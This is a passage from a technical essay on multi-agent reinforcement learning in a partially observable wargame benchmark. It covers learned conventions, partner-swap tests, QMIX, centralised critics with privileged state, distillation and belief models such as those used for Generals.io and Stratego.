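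Their case study is a game for four agents. At each step, an agent receives the previous actions of its two neighbours, picks its own action and guesses what the others are picking. The reward is the share of correct guesses. They trained IPPO agents with and without memory, as well as blind agents that received no input, not even the time step given to the blind StarCraft agents. After training, they replaced two agents with scripted ones. Each scripted agent starts every game at a random point in a cycle of actions and repeats each action for a few steps before moving on to the next.

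| Score | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by scripts | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because a team can score highly if everyone sticks to a fixed pattern of actions. The agents that could see had learned to act in much the same way. Their actions shared little information with their observations or memory, and their scores fell about as much as the blind agents' when their partners changed.

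The researchers then trained new agents alongside two scripted partners from the start. Agents with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycles. Those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed to predict their partners. The same kind of network can therefore learn to infer a partner's hidden state when conventions are not enough. Tessera and colleagues blame the benchmarks, which let teams succeed by convention, rather than the learning algorithms.

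Conventions are unusually easy in this game because the team only has to be predictable to itself. In combat, a fixed pattern of actions also has to work against the enemy, so the evidence from SMAX is weaker. In the five-a-side games modelled on SMACv2, Tessera and colleagues found that agents with memory beat those without by a large margin, as one would expect if agents were inferring something from the past. The information that actions shared with observations was about 22 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and with memory about 33 per cent, compared with 69 and 32 per cent in Hanabi. From this they conclude that a benchmark could demand more reliance on history.

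Those percentages are hard to interpret. The maximum is the entropy of ten equally likely actions, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Agents that spend most of a fight attacking use their ten actions unequally, so the percentages could be well below 100% even if the agents' actions followed entirely from what they see and remember. The SMAX settings also let agents see the enemies' actions, so these teams knew the enemy much better than a wargame team does. The study shows that agents trained together can replace inference with convention, but it gives little reason to think that SMAX teams mostly do so. The question remains open for the wargame.

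### Is a convention a legitimate solution?

If the same agents always play together, a convention is a good solution. The goal in a Dec-POMDP is to find the joint policy with the highest expected reward, whether or not the agents understand one another. If two shooters cannot see which enemy is weak, "always shoot left" doubles their score, and inference could not do better. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that agents can exchange their policies during training, which makes those policies common knowledge, so each agent may legitimately rely on how its teammates will behave.

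The wargame fits this case because one training run produces all three red policies, and they play only with each other. The observation also lists enemies in id order, so the agents can easily find a convention like "shoot the first enemy in range", which picks the same target for all agents that can reach it.

The reply fails when the team changes. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how agents trained together usually develop arbitrary conventions that work only within that group. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) attributes the problem to mismatched objectives, because training rewards a team whose members have adapted to each other, while the test pairs an agent with unfamiliar teammates. A military team could have this problem when a human takes over one of the operators or when someone retrains the tank's policy but not the infantry's.

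Tessera and colleagues' criticism also applies to fixed teams if the purpose is to measure reasoning. Agents can win often without working out what the enemy is hiding, because they may have learned a habit that happens to beat the scripted opponent.

### What swapping partners would show

Researchers who study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice, test for conventions by training several teams separately and then swapping partners. Each team uses a different random seed, which makes its training run differ from the others. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes three scores. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, cross-play pairs it with partners from other runs of the same method, and held-out cross-play pairs it with partners trained by different methods.

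Suppose neither of the two shooters can see which enemy is weak, and half of the training runs settle on "always left" while the other half settle on "always right". Each team scores 1/2 when its own members play together. When shooters from different runs are paired, half the time they share a habit and score 1/2. Otherwise, each enemy receives one shot, nothing dies and they score 0. The average in cross-play is therefore 1/4, the same as for two agents that pick at random, so on average the convention helps only within the team that formed it.

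Five training runs in the wargame would produce five tanks, five chariots and five infantry units. Taking one of each gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible teams, of which five are the original teams and 120 mix agents from different runs. If the mixed teams won about as often as the original ones, the agents would be coordinating through their observations or through habits that agents learn in every run. If the mixed teams won much less often, the original teams would be relying on conventions specific to their own run.

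Testing whether hidden enemy data cause this reliance would also require five runs in which agents see the enemy's timers and fields of view. If the gap between original and mixed teams were just as large in those runs, the conventions would come from training together, not from the missing data. Yao and colleagues report no such swaps. The WarGame Challenge includes a self-play option, but there self-play means that two learning sides play each other.

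Researchers have worked out several precautions for these tests:

- Ideally, separate groups would each write their own version of the algorithm before the agents meet. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compares this with the usual shortcut of changing only the random seed and finds no meaningful difference in the scores.
- Cross-play by itself is not a rigorous test, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), because all the partners come from the same algorithm. The study therefore also pairs each agent with 40 partners trained by ordinary methods.
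- Agents that are still learning distort the result. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) switches learning off and replays 500 games in which trained predators hunt trained prey. Each predator also plays with a partner from another seed and with one that moves at random. The random partner shows how much a single skilled predator achieves without any coordination.

A low cross-play score would still not prove that the agents ignore their observations. For example, two teams might both target the enemy with the most attackers and least health, but one might break any remaining ties by lowest id and the other by highest. Both rules depend on the current observation, yet a mixed team would split its fire whenever two enemies tied on attackers and health.

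*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* addresses this problem with signals that a new partner can recover independently. In its opening example, two agents from separate training runs have to pick the same card without communicating, and the proposed signal is where each agent directs its attention. The wargame's attack fields could serve the same purpose. If these fields always arrive, a tank from one run and a chariot from another receive the same attacker counts, so both can pick the enemy that the most operators can reach. They would still need an order agreed beforehand for enemies that tie on attackers and health.

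## What may training know that the players may not?

Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm can use privileged information, meaning facts that no agent will have during play. In the wargame, this includes the 27 numbers about the enemy that the simulator withholds from each agent.

A policy trained with privileged information still can't react to an enemy's reload timer in play, because the timer is not among its inputs. The timer can only affect which policy training produces, by changing how the algorithm scores the actions the agents try.

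### How QMIX mixes the agents' Q-values

QMIX, as Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, gives each agent a network that calculates Q-values from that agent's own history. During training, a second network, the mixing network, combines the Q-values of the chosen actions into one value for the team:

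Qₜₒₜ = w(s) · f( W(s) q + b(s) ) + c(s), with every entry of W(s) and w(s) at least 0

Here *q* is the list of the agents' Q-values, *s* is the global state, and *f* is a fixed increasing function. Small networks compute the weights W and w and the offsets b and c from *s*. They take the absolute value of each weight, so no weight is negative, but the offsets can have either sign. Training fits Qₜₒₜ to the team's reward plus the discounted best Qₜₒₜ of the next step, much as in the ordinary Q-value update.

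Since no weight is negative, raising one agent's Q-value never lowers Qₜₒₜ. Suppose the red tank has a Q-value of 2 for raiding and 1 for holding, and the red infantry has 3 for shooting and 1 for waiting. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats the mixing as a weighted sum, with the invented weights below. Rashid and colleagues found that the mixing learned on SMAC was close to a weighted sum at most time steps.

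| Joint action | Chariot ready: 0.5 × tank + 1 × infantry − 1 | Chariot unready: 2 × tank + 0.1 × infantry + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raid, shoot | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Raid, wait | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Hold, shoot | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Hold, wait | 0.5 | 3.1 |

The blue chariot's readiness changes every value in the table, but "raid, shoot" ranks first in both columns. The agents choose that pair if each takes the action with its own highest Q-value. They don't need the global state to do this, so the mixing network can be discarded after training.

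The state affects what the agents learn. When Qₜₒₜ is too low, training raises each agent's Q-value in proportion to its weight. The tank's Q-value rises 20 times as much as the infantry's with the weights for an unready chariot, but only half as much with the weights for a ready one. A stop time that neither agent observed can therefore determine which of them gets more of the credit. The offset c(s) can also lower the team's expected result when the chariot is ready, without lowering the Q-value of any agent's action.

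### When the best action depends on a hidden fact

The non-negative weights limit what QMIX can represent, as Amato also notes. According to Rashid and colleagues, QMIX cannot represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. The two shooters who must pick the same enemy are in such a game.

Hidden attributes create a further difficulty because the better action may depend on a fact the agent lacks. In the earlier example, the red tank's raid on a blue chariot with infantry beside it is worth +0.40 if the chariot is unready and −0.65 if it is ready, while holding is worth 0. If the tank cannot tell whether the chariot is ready, and the chariot is unready 70 per cent of the time, raiding is the better choice, worth 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.085 on average.

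The tank has one Q-value for raiding and one for holding, and the mixing network has to keep them in the same order in both states. If raiding has the higher Q-value, the network can fit the unready state exactly, but in the ready state it can at best give both actions the same value. If holding has the higher Q-value, the network can fit the ready state but not the unready one. Training minimises the squared error, which is proportional to 0.3 × 0.65² = 0.127 in the first case and 0.7 × 0.40² = 0.112 in the second. QMIX therefore learns to hold, which is the wrong choice.

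With these payoffs, the error occurs whenever the chariot is unready between about 62 and 73 per cent of the time. A mixing network that received the agents' histories but not the state would fit the average of 0.085 and rank raiding first. The calculation shows that hidden data can distort a policy that never receives them, though it comes from the formula, not an experiment, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible error.

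### Does the state help QMIX in practice?

Giving training access to the full game state helps a good deal on StarCraft. Rashid and colleagues removed the state from parts of QMIX and trained the reduced versions on three SMAC maps. The simplest version adds up the agents' Q-values and ignores the state. Adding an offset that depends on the state improved it, though it remained worse than full QMIX. Another version kept the offset but weighted the Q-values with learned weights that did not depend on the state. It did very poorly with three stalkers and five zealots a side, but beat the sum with an offset on the other two maps. They conclude that the state is extremely important for performance but does not explain all of QMIX's advantage. In further tests, they traced much of the rest to an extra layer in the mixing network, which makes the network easier to train.

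SMAC's global state differs from the wargame's, however. The description of SMAC's global state lists the positions and visible features of all units, plus the reload timers and last actions of the agents' own side, but not enemy reload timers. The gain on SMAC therefore probably comes from information about teammates and about enemies out of sight. The wargame's global state does include the enemy's timers and fields of view, so the QMIX teams that Yao and colleagues trained learned with the help of the hidden attributes. How much these attributes helped is unknown.

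### A critic that sees the enemy's gun

Algorithms such as MAPPO adjust the policy directly, and privileged information enters through the critic. The average adjustment is proportional to

E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ]

Each policy update multiplies the critic's score by the change in the policy's parameters that makes action *a* more likely after history *h*. The score determines how large the update is and whether it makes the action more or less likely. The policy π takes only *h* as input, so the critic can receive the enemy's timers in training without the policy needing them in play.

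A small game shows what the critic's extra information does. A red tank faces an enemy whose gun is equally likely to be loaded or reloading. The tank's reward for charging is +1 if the gun is reloading and −1 if it is loaded, and its reward for holding is 0. It can also look first to see whether the gun is loaded, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

A critic that sees the gun scores a blind charge at +1 in half the games and −1 in the other half, while a critic that has only the tank's history always scores it at 0. The tank's policy can't tell the two kinds of game apart, so the +1 and −1 adjustments cancel over many games. The two critics therefore have the same average effect on the policy, but the better-informed critic's adjustments are noisier.

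*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved the equivalent result for teams. On average, a critic that receives every agent's history, with or without the global state, changes each policy exactly as a critic with only that agent's history would. In theory, then, a centralised critic does not make a team cooperate better, and its policy updates vary more from game to game.

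They illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff:

| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best score is 11, when both agents pick A. But while agent 2 is still choosing at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so it learns to pick C. A critic given both choices can learn that A with A scores 11, but agent 1 can't control agent 2's choice, so the scores for its own A still average −6.3.

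The proof assumes that the critic has already learned accurate values. In practice, the critic has to learn them from a limited number of games, and seeing the state can make that easier.

### Why the state alone can mislead a critic

Many algorithms have given the critic the global state but not the agents' histories. Baisero and Amato (2021) showed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this is a problem because, although the state determines how the battle develops, an agent's next action depends on what it remembers, which the state does not record.

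Suppose that early in training the red tank rarely looks. In most games it charges or holds blindly, equally often, but after a look it makes the right choice. A critic that receives only the state learns that games with a reloading enemy are worth about +0.5 and games with a loaded enemy about −0.5. A common way to score an action is

reward + critic's value after the action − critic's value before it

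Looking doesn't change the gun, so the state-only critic gives the same value before and after, and looking scores −0.1, the penalty for doing it. Charging and holding without looking both score 0 on average. Training therefore makes the tank look even less often.

A critic that receives both the history and the state can assign different values before and after the tank looks. After the look, the value is 1 if the gun is reloading, because the tank will charge, and 0 if the gun is loaded, because the tank will hold. The average is 0.5, compared with 0 before the look, so looking scores 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 and the tank learns to look. An algorithm that scores actions by the rewards of many later steps relies less on the critic, so a state-only critic harms it less.

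Baisero and Amato proved the general version for a single agent. The policy update requires the value of the agent's history. If the critic receives both the history and the state, its values average to the correct one over the states possible given that history, but if it receives only the state, they generally don't. For an agent with memory, a fixed value for each state usually doesn't exist, because the agent can reach the same state with different memories at different times. State-only critics are safe when the policy is reactive and each observation determines the whole state, but in that case no information is hidden from the agent.

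They tested this on eight navigation tasks that require memory or information gathering, with 20 training runs per method. In Heaven-Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to learn whether heaven is to the left or the right of a fork. In both versions of this task, only the agent whose critic received both history and state learned the solution. The state-only critic was competitive on one task. On the others it failed, settled on poor behaviour or, in one case, collapsed after a promising start. The combined critic matched or beat the best alternative on every task.

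The wargame's global state has the same gap. It includes the blue chariot's stop time, but not how long the red infantry has been watching the chariot. A state-only critic therefore gives the same value whether or not the team has learned that the chariot is ready.

Lyu and colleagues showed that the bias of a state-only critic has no upper limit for teams, and they advise against such critics when agents must seek out information. But in their experiments on common benchmarks, they found no significant difference between types of critic on most tasks. They think this is because the benchmarks often hide too little for the bias to matter.

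*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports that critics given both history and state often do best, including in variants of MAPPO, and that the highest scores can come from a version whose inputs someone has cut down to the relevant ones. But when Rashid and colleagues added the state to the critic of COMA, another team-learning algorithm, its results got worse on a StarCraft map with two stalkers and three zealots a side.

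### What the state adds if the history already suffices

Baisero and Amato suggest that the true state helps the critic by acting as a hint, even if the policy update requires only the value of the history. To judge a situation from its history, a critic must infer what the history implies about the hidden facts, which is hard to learn. The true state is one example of what those facts could be. They argue that any other state equally consistent with the history would work as well, and that the true one is just the easiest to obtain from a simulator.

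Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, worked out which errors the state removes when training is limited. They compared two versions of one algorithm for a single agent. In one, the critic receives the agent's memory, and in the other it receives the memory and the state. For each, they derived an upper limit on the critic's error:

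memory only: ε(learning) + ε(form) + ε(shift) + ε(aliasing)

memory and state: ε(learning) + ε(form) + ε(shift)

- **Learning** error shrinks with the number of updates *K*, in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many updates.
- **Form** error is the distance between the true values and the best critic of the permitted mathematical form.
- **Shift** error arises because the algorithm updates the critic in one set of situations using estimates from situations a few steps later.
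- **Aliasing** error arises when the agent's memory treats different histories as the same.

Aliasing depends on the agent's belief, which is a probability distribution over what is hidden, given what the agent has seen. Suppose a reactive agent sees a blue chariot, and half of the chariots it meets are ready to fire. Given only the current observation, the probability that this one is ready is 0.5. Given the full history, which shows that the chariot has stood still for ten steps, the probability is 1. The aliasing term adds up such differences over the rest of the game. It disappears when the critic receives the state, because the critic no longer has to guess from a poor memory when the chariot stopped.

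A similar term disappears from the bound on how far the final policy falls short, but a different term may grow. This is because the algorithm has to turn the critic's scores into a change of policy, and scores that depend on facts outside the agent's memory are harder to fit.

The limits do not show how large these errors are in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a game's total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, but the aliasing term can reach 200 even if the two beliefs differ by only 0.01 at every step. The proofs also assume a fixed rule for updating the memory and a critic that is a weighted sum of given features, whereas agents in the wargame learn what to remember. Both limits measure the shortfall from the best policy with the same memory, so a better critic does not make up for a memory that is too small.

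### Choosing which hidden fields to reveal to the critic

The critic does not need the whole state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a single agent, the policy update stays correct on average when the critic sees the history plus any signal that depends on the state. A designer could give the wargame's critic the enemy's stop times and omit the other hidden numbers.

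Two tests have been proposed for choosing which signal to give the critic during training. The first can be run before training, on games played by any policy, even a random one. It removes the part of the signal and of the future reward that the history already predicts, then checks whether what is left of the two is related. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without it, and compares how well they predict the reward.

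The tests were checked on an artificial problem in which each state has five features. The agent sees the first two, and the reward depends almost entirely on the last two. The table shows the total reward during training, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Features the critic receives besides the history | Reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| None | 106 ± 16 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 108 ± 16 |
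| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123 ± 18 |
| All five | 119 ± 18 |

The critic with features 4 and 5 did better than the one without extra features by about two standard errors. This is moderate evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks because 123 is the best result among the seven partial signals tried. The difference between 123 and 119 is well within the noise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a well-chosen part of the state can match the whole, but not that it does better.

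On 12 standard memory tasks with 20 runs each, the partial signal again usually matched or beat the full state. The full-state critic struggled on Concentration, perhaps because its input contained many irrelevant numbers, and the critic without any privileged information did best on Repeat First. For six of the 12 tasks, Ebi and colleagues show only the most successful partial signal, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

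In the wargame, these tests would probably pick out the stop time more often than the two fields that show whom an enemy can see and whom it can attack. Those two fields add little to the history, because an agent can in principle calculate them for any enemy in view.

### Copying a teacher that sees everything

A more direct way to use privileged information is to train a teacher that receives the full state and then train a student, which receives only its own observations, to copy what the teacher does. This is called distillation. In the game with the loaded gun, it works out badly:

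| Player | What it does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Charges if the gun is reloading, holds if it is loaded | 0.5 |
| Student copying the teacher | Charges in half the games, at random | 0 |
| Player that looks first | Pays 0.1, then acts like the teacher | 0.4 |

The student can't see the gun, and the teacher it learns from charges half the time. If the student also charges half the time, half of its charges meet a loaded gun, and its gains and losses cancel. Its best policy is to look first. The teacher never demonstrates looking, because it already sees the gun and would lose 0.1 for nothing, so more demonstrations would not help.

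Copying can lose reward even when the student has no way to look. If the gun is reloading in 80 per cent of games, a student that charges 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, while one that always charges earns 0.6.

In a team, copying a teacher can also keep the students from learning a useful convention. In the earlier example, two shooters must hit the same weak enemy. A teacher that sees the enemies' health sends both shots at the weak one and scores 1. Two students that can't see it learn only that the teacher shoots left and right equally often, so each picks at random and they score 1/4 on average. If both always shot left, they would average 1/2.

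Rashid and colleagues raised this objection to a 2019 method by Lin and others, which trains one controller on all agents' observations and then trains each agent to imitate it. Lambrechts and colleagues later also described imitation of a privileged policy as suboptimal, and Ebi and colleagues added that such methods often lack theoretical guarantees. Neither group measured how much reward imitation loses. Both point to a 2021 remedy by Warrington and others, which constrains the teacher so that a student copying it learns the best policy for the student's own observations. In the gun game, such a teacher would have to look before charging, even though it doesn't need to.

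Ebi and colleagues suggest another use for the teacher, giving its chosen action to the critic as a privileged signal. If the teacher chooses "charge", the critic can infer that the gun is reloading, while the policy still learns from its own rewards. By their theorem, this does not bias the policy update.

How much a student would lose by copying its teacher in the wargame depends on how well it can infer what the teacher sees. An agent with memory that has watched a chariot stand still can work out the stop time, so it would lose little by copying a teacher that sees the timer. It would lose more when the chariot has just come out of cover. A teacher that knows where every enemy is would have no reason to scout, so its students would have no scouting to copy.

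### How large is the gain?

On SMACv2, a better-informed critic appears to help little. Ellis and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing MAPPO with IPPO, which trains without the global state. The two performed nearly identically on all the maps, with three runs per method.

This result agrees with the theory, which predicts the same average update from both kinds of critic. The result is weaker evidence about hidden attributes, because the enemies that matter to an agent in SMACv2 are usually within its view. Also, if SMACv2's global state follows the original SMAC's, it contains no enemy reload timers that could help MAPPO. The comparison also doesn't apply to QMIX, which uses the state to help divide credit among the agents.

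The opposite result comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of StarCraft II, in which players also build bases and manage an economy. AlphaStar is a single agent that commands a whole army, not a team of agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that it rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. During training, AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations as well as its own. In play, AlphaStar used only its policy, which did not receive the opponent's observations.

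Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with and without the opponent's observations in the critic. All the agents trained against fixed opponents on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. The average win rate was 82 per cent for agents whose critic received the opponent's observations and 22 per cent for the others.

Differences between the two games probably explain much of the gap in results. SMACv2 rewards agents for damage as soon as they inflict it, so even a critic with limited sight gets frequent feedback. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match, which came after thousands of steps, and the opponent's army and buildings were out of view for much of that time. Without the opponent's observations, its critic had to judge from one player's view whether a quiet stretch was going well. The 60 points measure the value of all this information together, so they are little evidence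 of what an enemy's reload timer alone is worth.

The wargame shares features with both games. It gives rewards as damage happens, as SMACv2 does, and on the small open map the enemy is nearly always in view. On the largest POAC map, a team may go a long time without meeting an enemy or earning any reward, so a better-informed critic is most likely to help there. Most of the help would probably come from knowing the positions of enemies the players can't see, rather than their timers.

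## Can agents work out what is hidden from them?

A critic that receives the enemy's timers can improve training, but during play, an agent that needs to react to a hidden attribute must estimate it from its own observations alone. While an enemy stays in view, an agent that knows POAC's rules can mostly do this by counting and measuring. Once the enemy has been out of sight, the attribute could have several values under those rules.

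Suppose a blue chariot drives behind cover and reappears four steps later, two hexagons from where red last saw it. If it took the shortest route, it moved in two of the four steps and stood still in the other two. It must stand still for two steps before it can fire, so it is ready only if both moves came first. Two moves and two halts can come in six orders, so if all six are equally likely, the chariot is ready with probability 1/6. If this opponent always drives straight to its next position and waits there, the probability is 1.

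In the earlier raid on a chariot with infantry beside it, the red tank gained 0.40 points on average if the chariot was unready and lost 0.65 if it was ready. The raid gains points on average if the chance that the chariot is ready is below 0.40 / 1.05, or 38 per cent. Red should raid if the six orders are equally likely and hold back if the opponent always drives first. The rules do not determine which is true, so the agent has to learn the opponent's habits from experience.

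### Memory that learns from reward

A recurrent policy can learn such habits without extra components. At each step, its network combines the numbers in its memory with the new observation. Nobody specifies what the memory should contain, and the only training signal is the reward. If keeping track of a chariot's last move helps win more fights, training strengthens the parts of the network that do it.

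The gain from memory varies a great deal from task to task. In the particle tasks that Tessera and colleagues studied, memory raised MAPPO's average total reward by 14.84 in Speaker-Listener, 6.50 in Simple Reference and 2.50 in Simple Spread, though these gains are not directly comparable because the tasks have different rewards. In their experiment with scripted partners, agents' actions depended significantly more on observations and memory, as measured by shared information, when agents had to predict these partners than when all four agents had trained together.

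However, reward is a weak guide to what an agent should remember. Pritz and Leung object that reward does not predict the hidden state, and that a memory trained on it contains no measure of uncertainty. In the raid, for example, knowing the chariot's stop time was worth 0.20 points on average, while the damage from a single tank shot varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.48 points. A recurrent policy therefore has to detect an effect smaller than the random variation from one shot.

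### Memory that a designer builds

A designer can instead decide what the agent should remember and add it to the observation. Two agents for the online strategy game Generals.io work this way. In the game, two players move armies over a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each player's total land and army.

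Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, gave their agent four kinds of memory:

- the generals and castles (cells that produce army units) it has discovered;
- the cells it has explored;
- the cells it knows the opponent has seen;
- the last seven moves of each side.

The agent did not know when it had last seen a cell or how large the army there had been. It learned first from human games and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. It reached the top 25 on the public ladder. It won 54.8 per cent of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest rule-based program, but only about 10 per cent of its games against the top five players.

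The successor agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) fills both gaps. For every cell, it receives the size of the enemy army it last saw there and the number of steps since then, Δt, coded as log(1 + Δt)/5. The code is 0 for a cell in view, 0.48 after 10 steps and 0.92 after 100, so it separates recent sightings more finely than old ones.

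The new agent also receives the opponent's scoreboard totals for the last 512 steps, which give indirect evidence of hidden events. A player loses 40 to 50 units when capturing a neutral castle, and each general or captured castle produces one unit every other turn. If the opponent's army suddenly shrinks by 45 units without a battle, it has probably taken a castle. If this is its first castle, its army will then grow by two units every other turn instead of one, apart from a bonus for land every 50 turns.

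This agent has no recurrent memory, so it knows about the past only through such inputs. It finished first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month deployment and won 82.5 per cent of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and its predecessor by 22 to 1. How much the better memory contributed is unknown, because the new agent also has a different kind of network and trained for 672 GPU-hours, against about 39 for the old one. Neither study compares an agent with and without its memory inputs.

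Straka and colleagues found a sign that the agent estimates where the unseen enemy general is. Its network is a transformer with 56 attention heads, each of which computes weights that determine how much each part of the board contributes to the head's output. In one head, the largest weight often fell on or near the enemy general before the agent had seen it. Their table covers 2,048 games and divides the board into blocks of 3 × 3 cells.

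| Stage of the game | Largest weight on the right block | Within one block of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| General seen | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess, for comparison | 1.6% | 12% |

The map rules partly explain the early result. They place the generals at least 17 steps apart, so a guess that only avoided the player's own surroundings would also beat a random one. The much larger jump after the first contact suggests that the network uses what it has seen of the enemy. Straka and colleagues caution that the pattern does not show that this head affects the agent's moves.

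A designer could build similar inputs for the wargame. For each enemy, an agent would receive its last known hexagon, the number of steps since the last sighting, and the number of steps the agent has watched it stand still. The last number is a lower limit on the hidden stop time. These inputs would respect the benchmark's rules, because the agent could calculate them all from its own past observations.

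### A belief trained on the true state

Counters record what an agent has seen, but they do not turn it into probabilities. A belief model does. Pritz and Leung train one on the simulator's true state before reinforcement learning starts, so the training signal is the hidden information itself instead of the reward. Their method, Belief-I2Q, has these steps:

1. The agents play at random for a short time. The simulator records each agent's history *h* and the true state *s*.
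2. An encoder network reads *s* and *h* and compresses what the history leaves open into a short code *z*.
3. A decoder network reads *h* and *z* and tries to reconstruct *s*, giving a mean and a variance for each hidden number.
4. In play, the agent has no true state and so no encoder. It draws several codes at random, decodes each one and averages the results into a belief *b(h)*.
5. The agent learns Q-values from its observation and *b(h)*, using I2Q, a method in which each agent learns separately.

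The belief model learns by maximising

E[ log p(s | h, z) ] − KL( q(z | s, h) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, to keep the distribution of the encoder's codes, *q*, close to the fixed distribution *p(z)* from which the agent will draw codes in play.

Pritz and Leung compared Belief-I2Q with two recurrent methods that learn only from reward, on small grid worlds with three training runs each. In the Oracle task, one of three treasures is valuable, and an agent that visits a fourth corner can see which one for a single time step. In the Gathering task, agents collect treasures that they can see only from nearby, and in the Escape Room they search for keys and an exit. Belief-I2Q ended with higher rewards than both other methods in all three tasks. It learned faster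 in Oracle and the Escape Room but more slowly in Gathering, where the belief has to cover every part of the map that no agent can see.

In the Oracle task, the belief is spread widely before the visit, with its centre near the midpoint of the three treasures. After the visit, it points to the correct treasure.

Pritz and Leung conclude that a belief model helps only if the history makes the hidden part of the state reasonably predictable. The history in the training data must also meet this condition, which is why the model failed in the honeycomb task after training on random movements.

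The wargame could have the same problem. Blue follows a script, so the recorded games would show its real behavior even if red moved at random. But random red units would seldom watch a chariot for ten steps, and on the large maps they might rarely meet the ambusher. The chariot behind cover also shows that a belief trained against one opponent can be wrong for another. I2Q's theory also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, but shots in the wargame hit by chance.

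### Beliefs about hidden types in Stratego

Recording games between trained players avoids the problem with random data. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* for Stratego, a board wargame that hides enemy attributes much as POAC does. Players see where every enemy piece stands, but its type is hidden until a battle reveals it. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

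The program Ataraxos first learns a policy by playing against itself. A belief network then learns to predict the true piece types from games played by the finished policy. During play, Ataraxos draws possible sets of enemy piece types from this network according to their likelihood. It plays out candidate moves under each set, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and uses these estimates to adjust its policy for the current move.

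Ataraxos, trained for a few thousand dollars, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The result shows that hidden attributes on a huge scale do not prevent superhuman play, but it doesn't measure how much the belief network contributes separately from the rest of the system.

The method would need changes for the wargame because a stop time changes at every step, whereas a Stratego piece keeps its type for the whole game. Looking ahead also requires a fast simulator during play and, in a team, some expectation of what the teammates will do. Teamwork doesn't rule the method out, since Sokota and colleagues also set new records with the same design in Hanabi, the cooperative card game, for every team size from two to five.

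### Why one best guess is not enough

The Oracle belief, centred on a spot without any treasure, shows a general difficulty with predicting a single position. Suppose a chariot has gone behind a ridge and is equally likely to be in row 3 or row 9 of the map. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts row 6, where the chariot certainly is not. This prediction has an average squared error of 9, while picking row 3 or row 9 at random gives 18, because half the picks are wrong by six rows. An agent can prepare sensibly for a chariot in row 3 or row 9, but preparing for one in row 6 is useless.

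Yang and colleagues designed GlobeDiff to address this problem. It produces complete candidate states that should each be possible, rather than an average. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic example in small steps.

Training works as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a true global state *s* from a recorded game, together with *x*, the observations available at that moment.
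2. One network reads both *s* and *x* and produces a code *z* of 16 numbers. The code can record what *x* leaves open, such as whether the chariot is in row 3 or row 9.
3. The algorithm mixes *s* with random noise ε. There are five noise levels, and at the highest the least of the state remains.
4. A second network receives the noisy state, *x*, *z* and the noise level *k*, and tries to predict the noise.
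5. A third network, the prior, reads only *x* and learns to produce codes like those in step 2.

All three networks learn by minimising

‖ ε − ε_θ( √ᾱₖ · s + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε, x, z, k ) ‖² + β · KL( q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z | x) )

Here ε_θ is the predicted noise, and ᾱₖ is the share of the state that remains at level *k*. The first term is the error in predicting the noise. The second, weighted by β, penalises codes that the prior could not have produced from the observations alone.

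During play, the agent draws a code from the prior, starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in five steps to get a candidate state ŝ. The policy then acts as if ŝ were the true state. One code should place the chariot in row 3 and another in row 9, but no code should place it in row 6.

### What the error bounds guarantee

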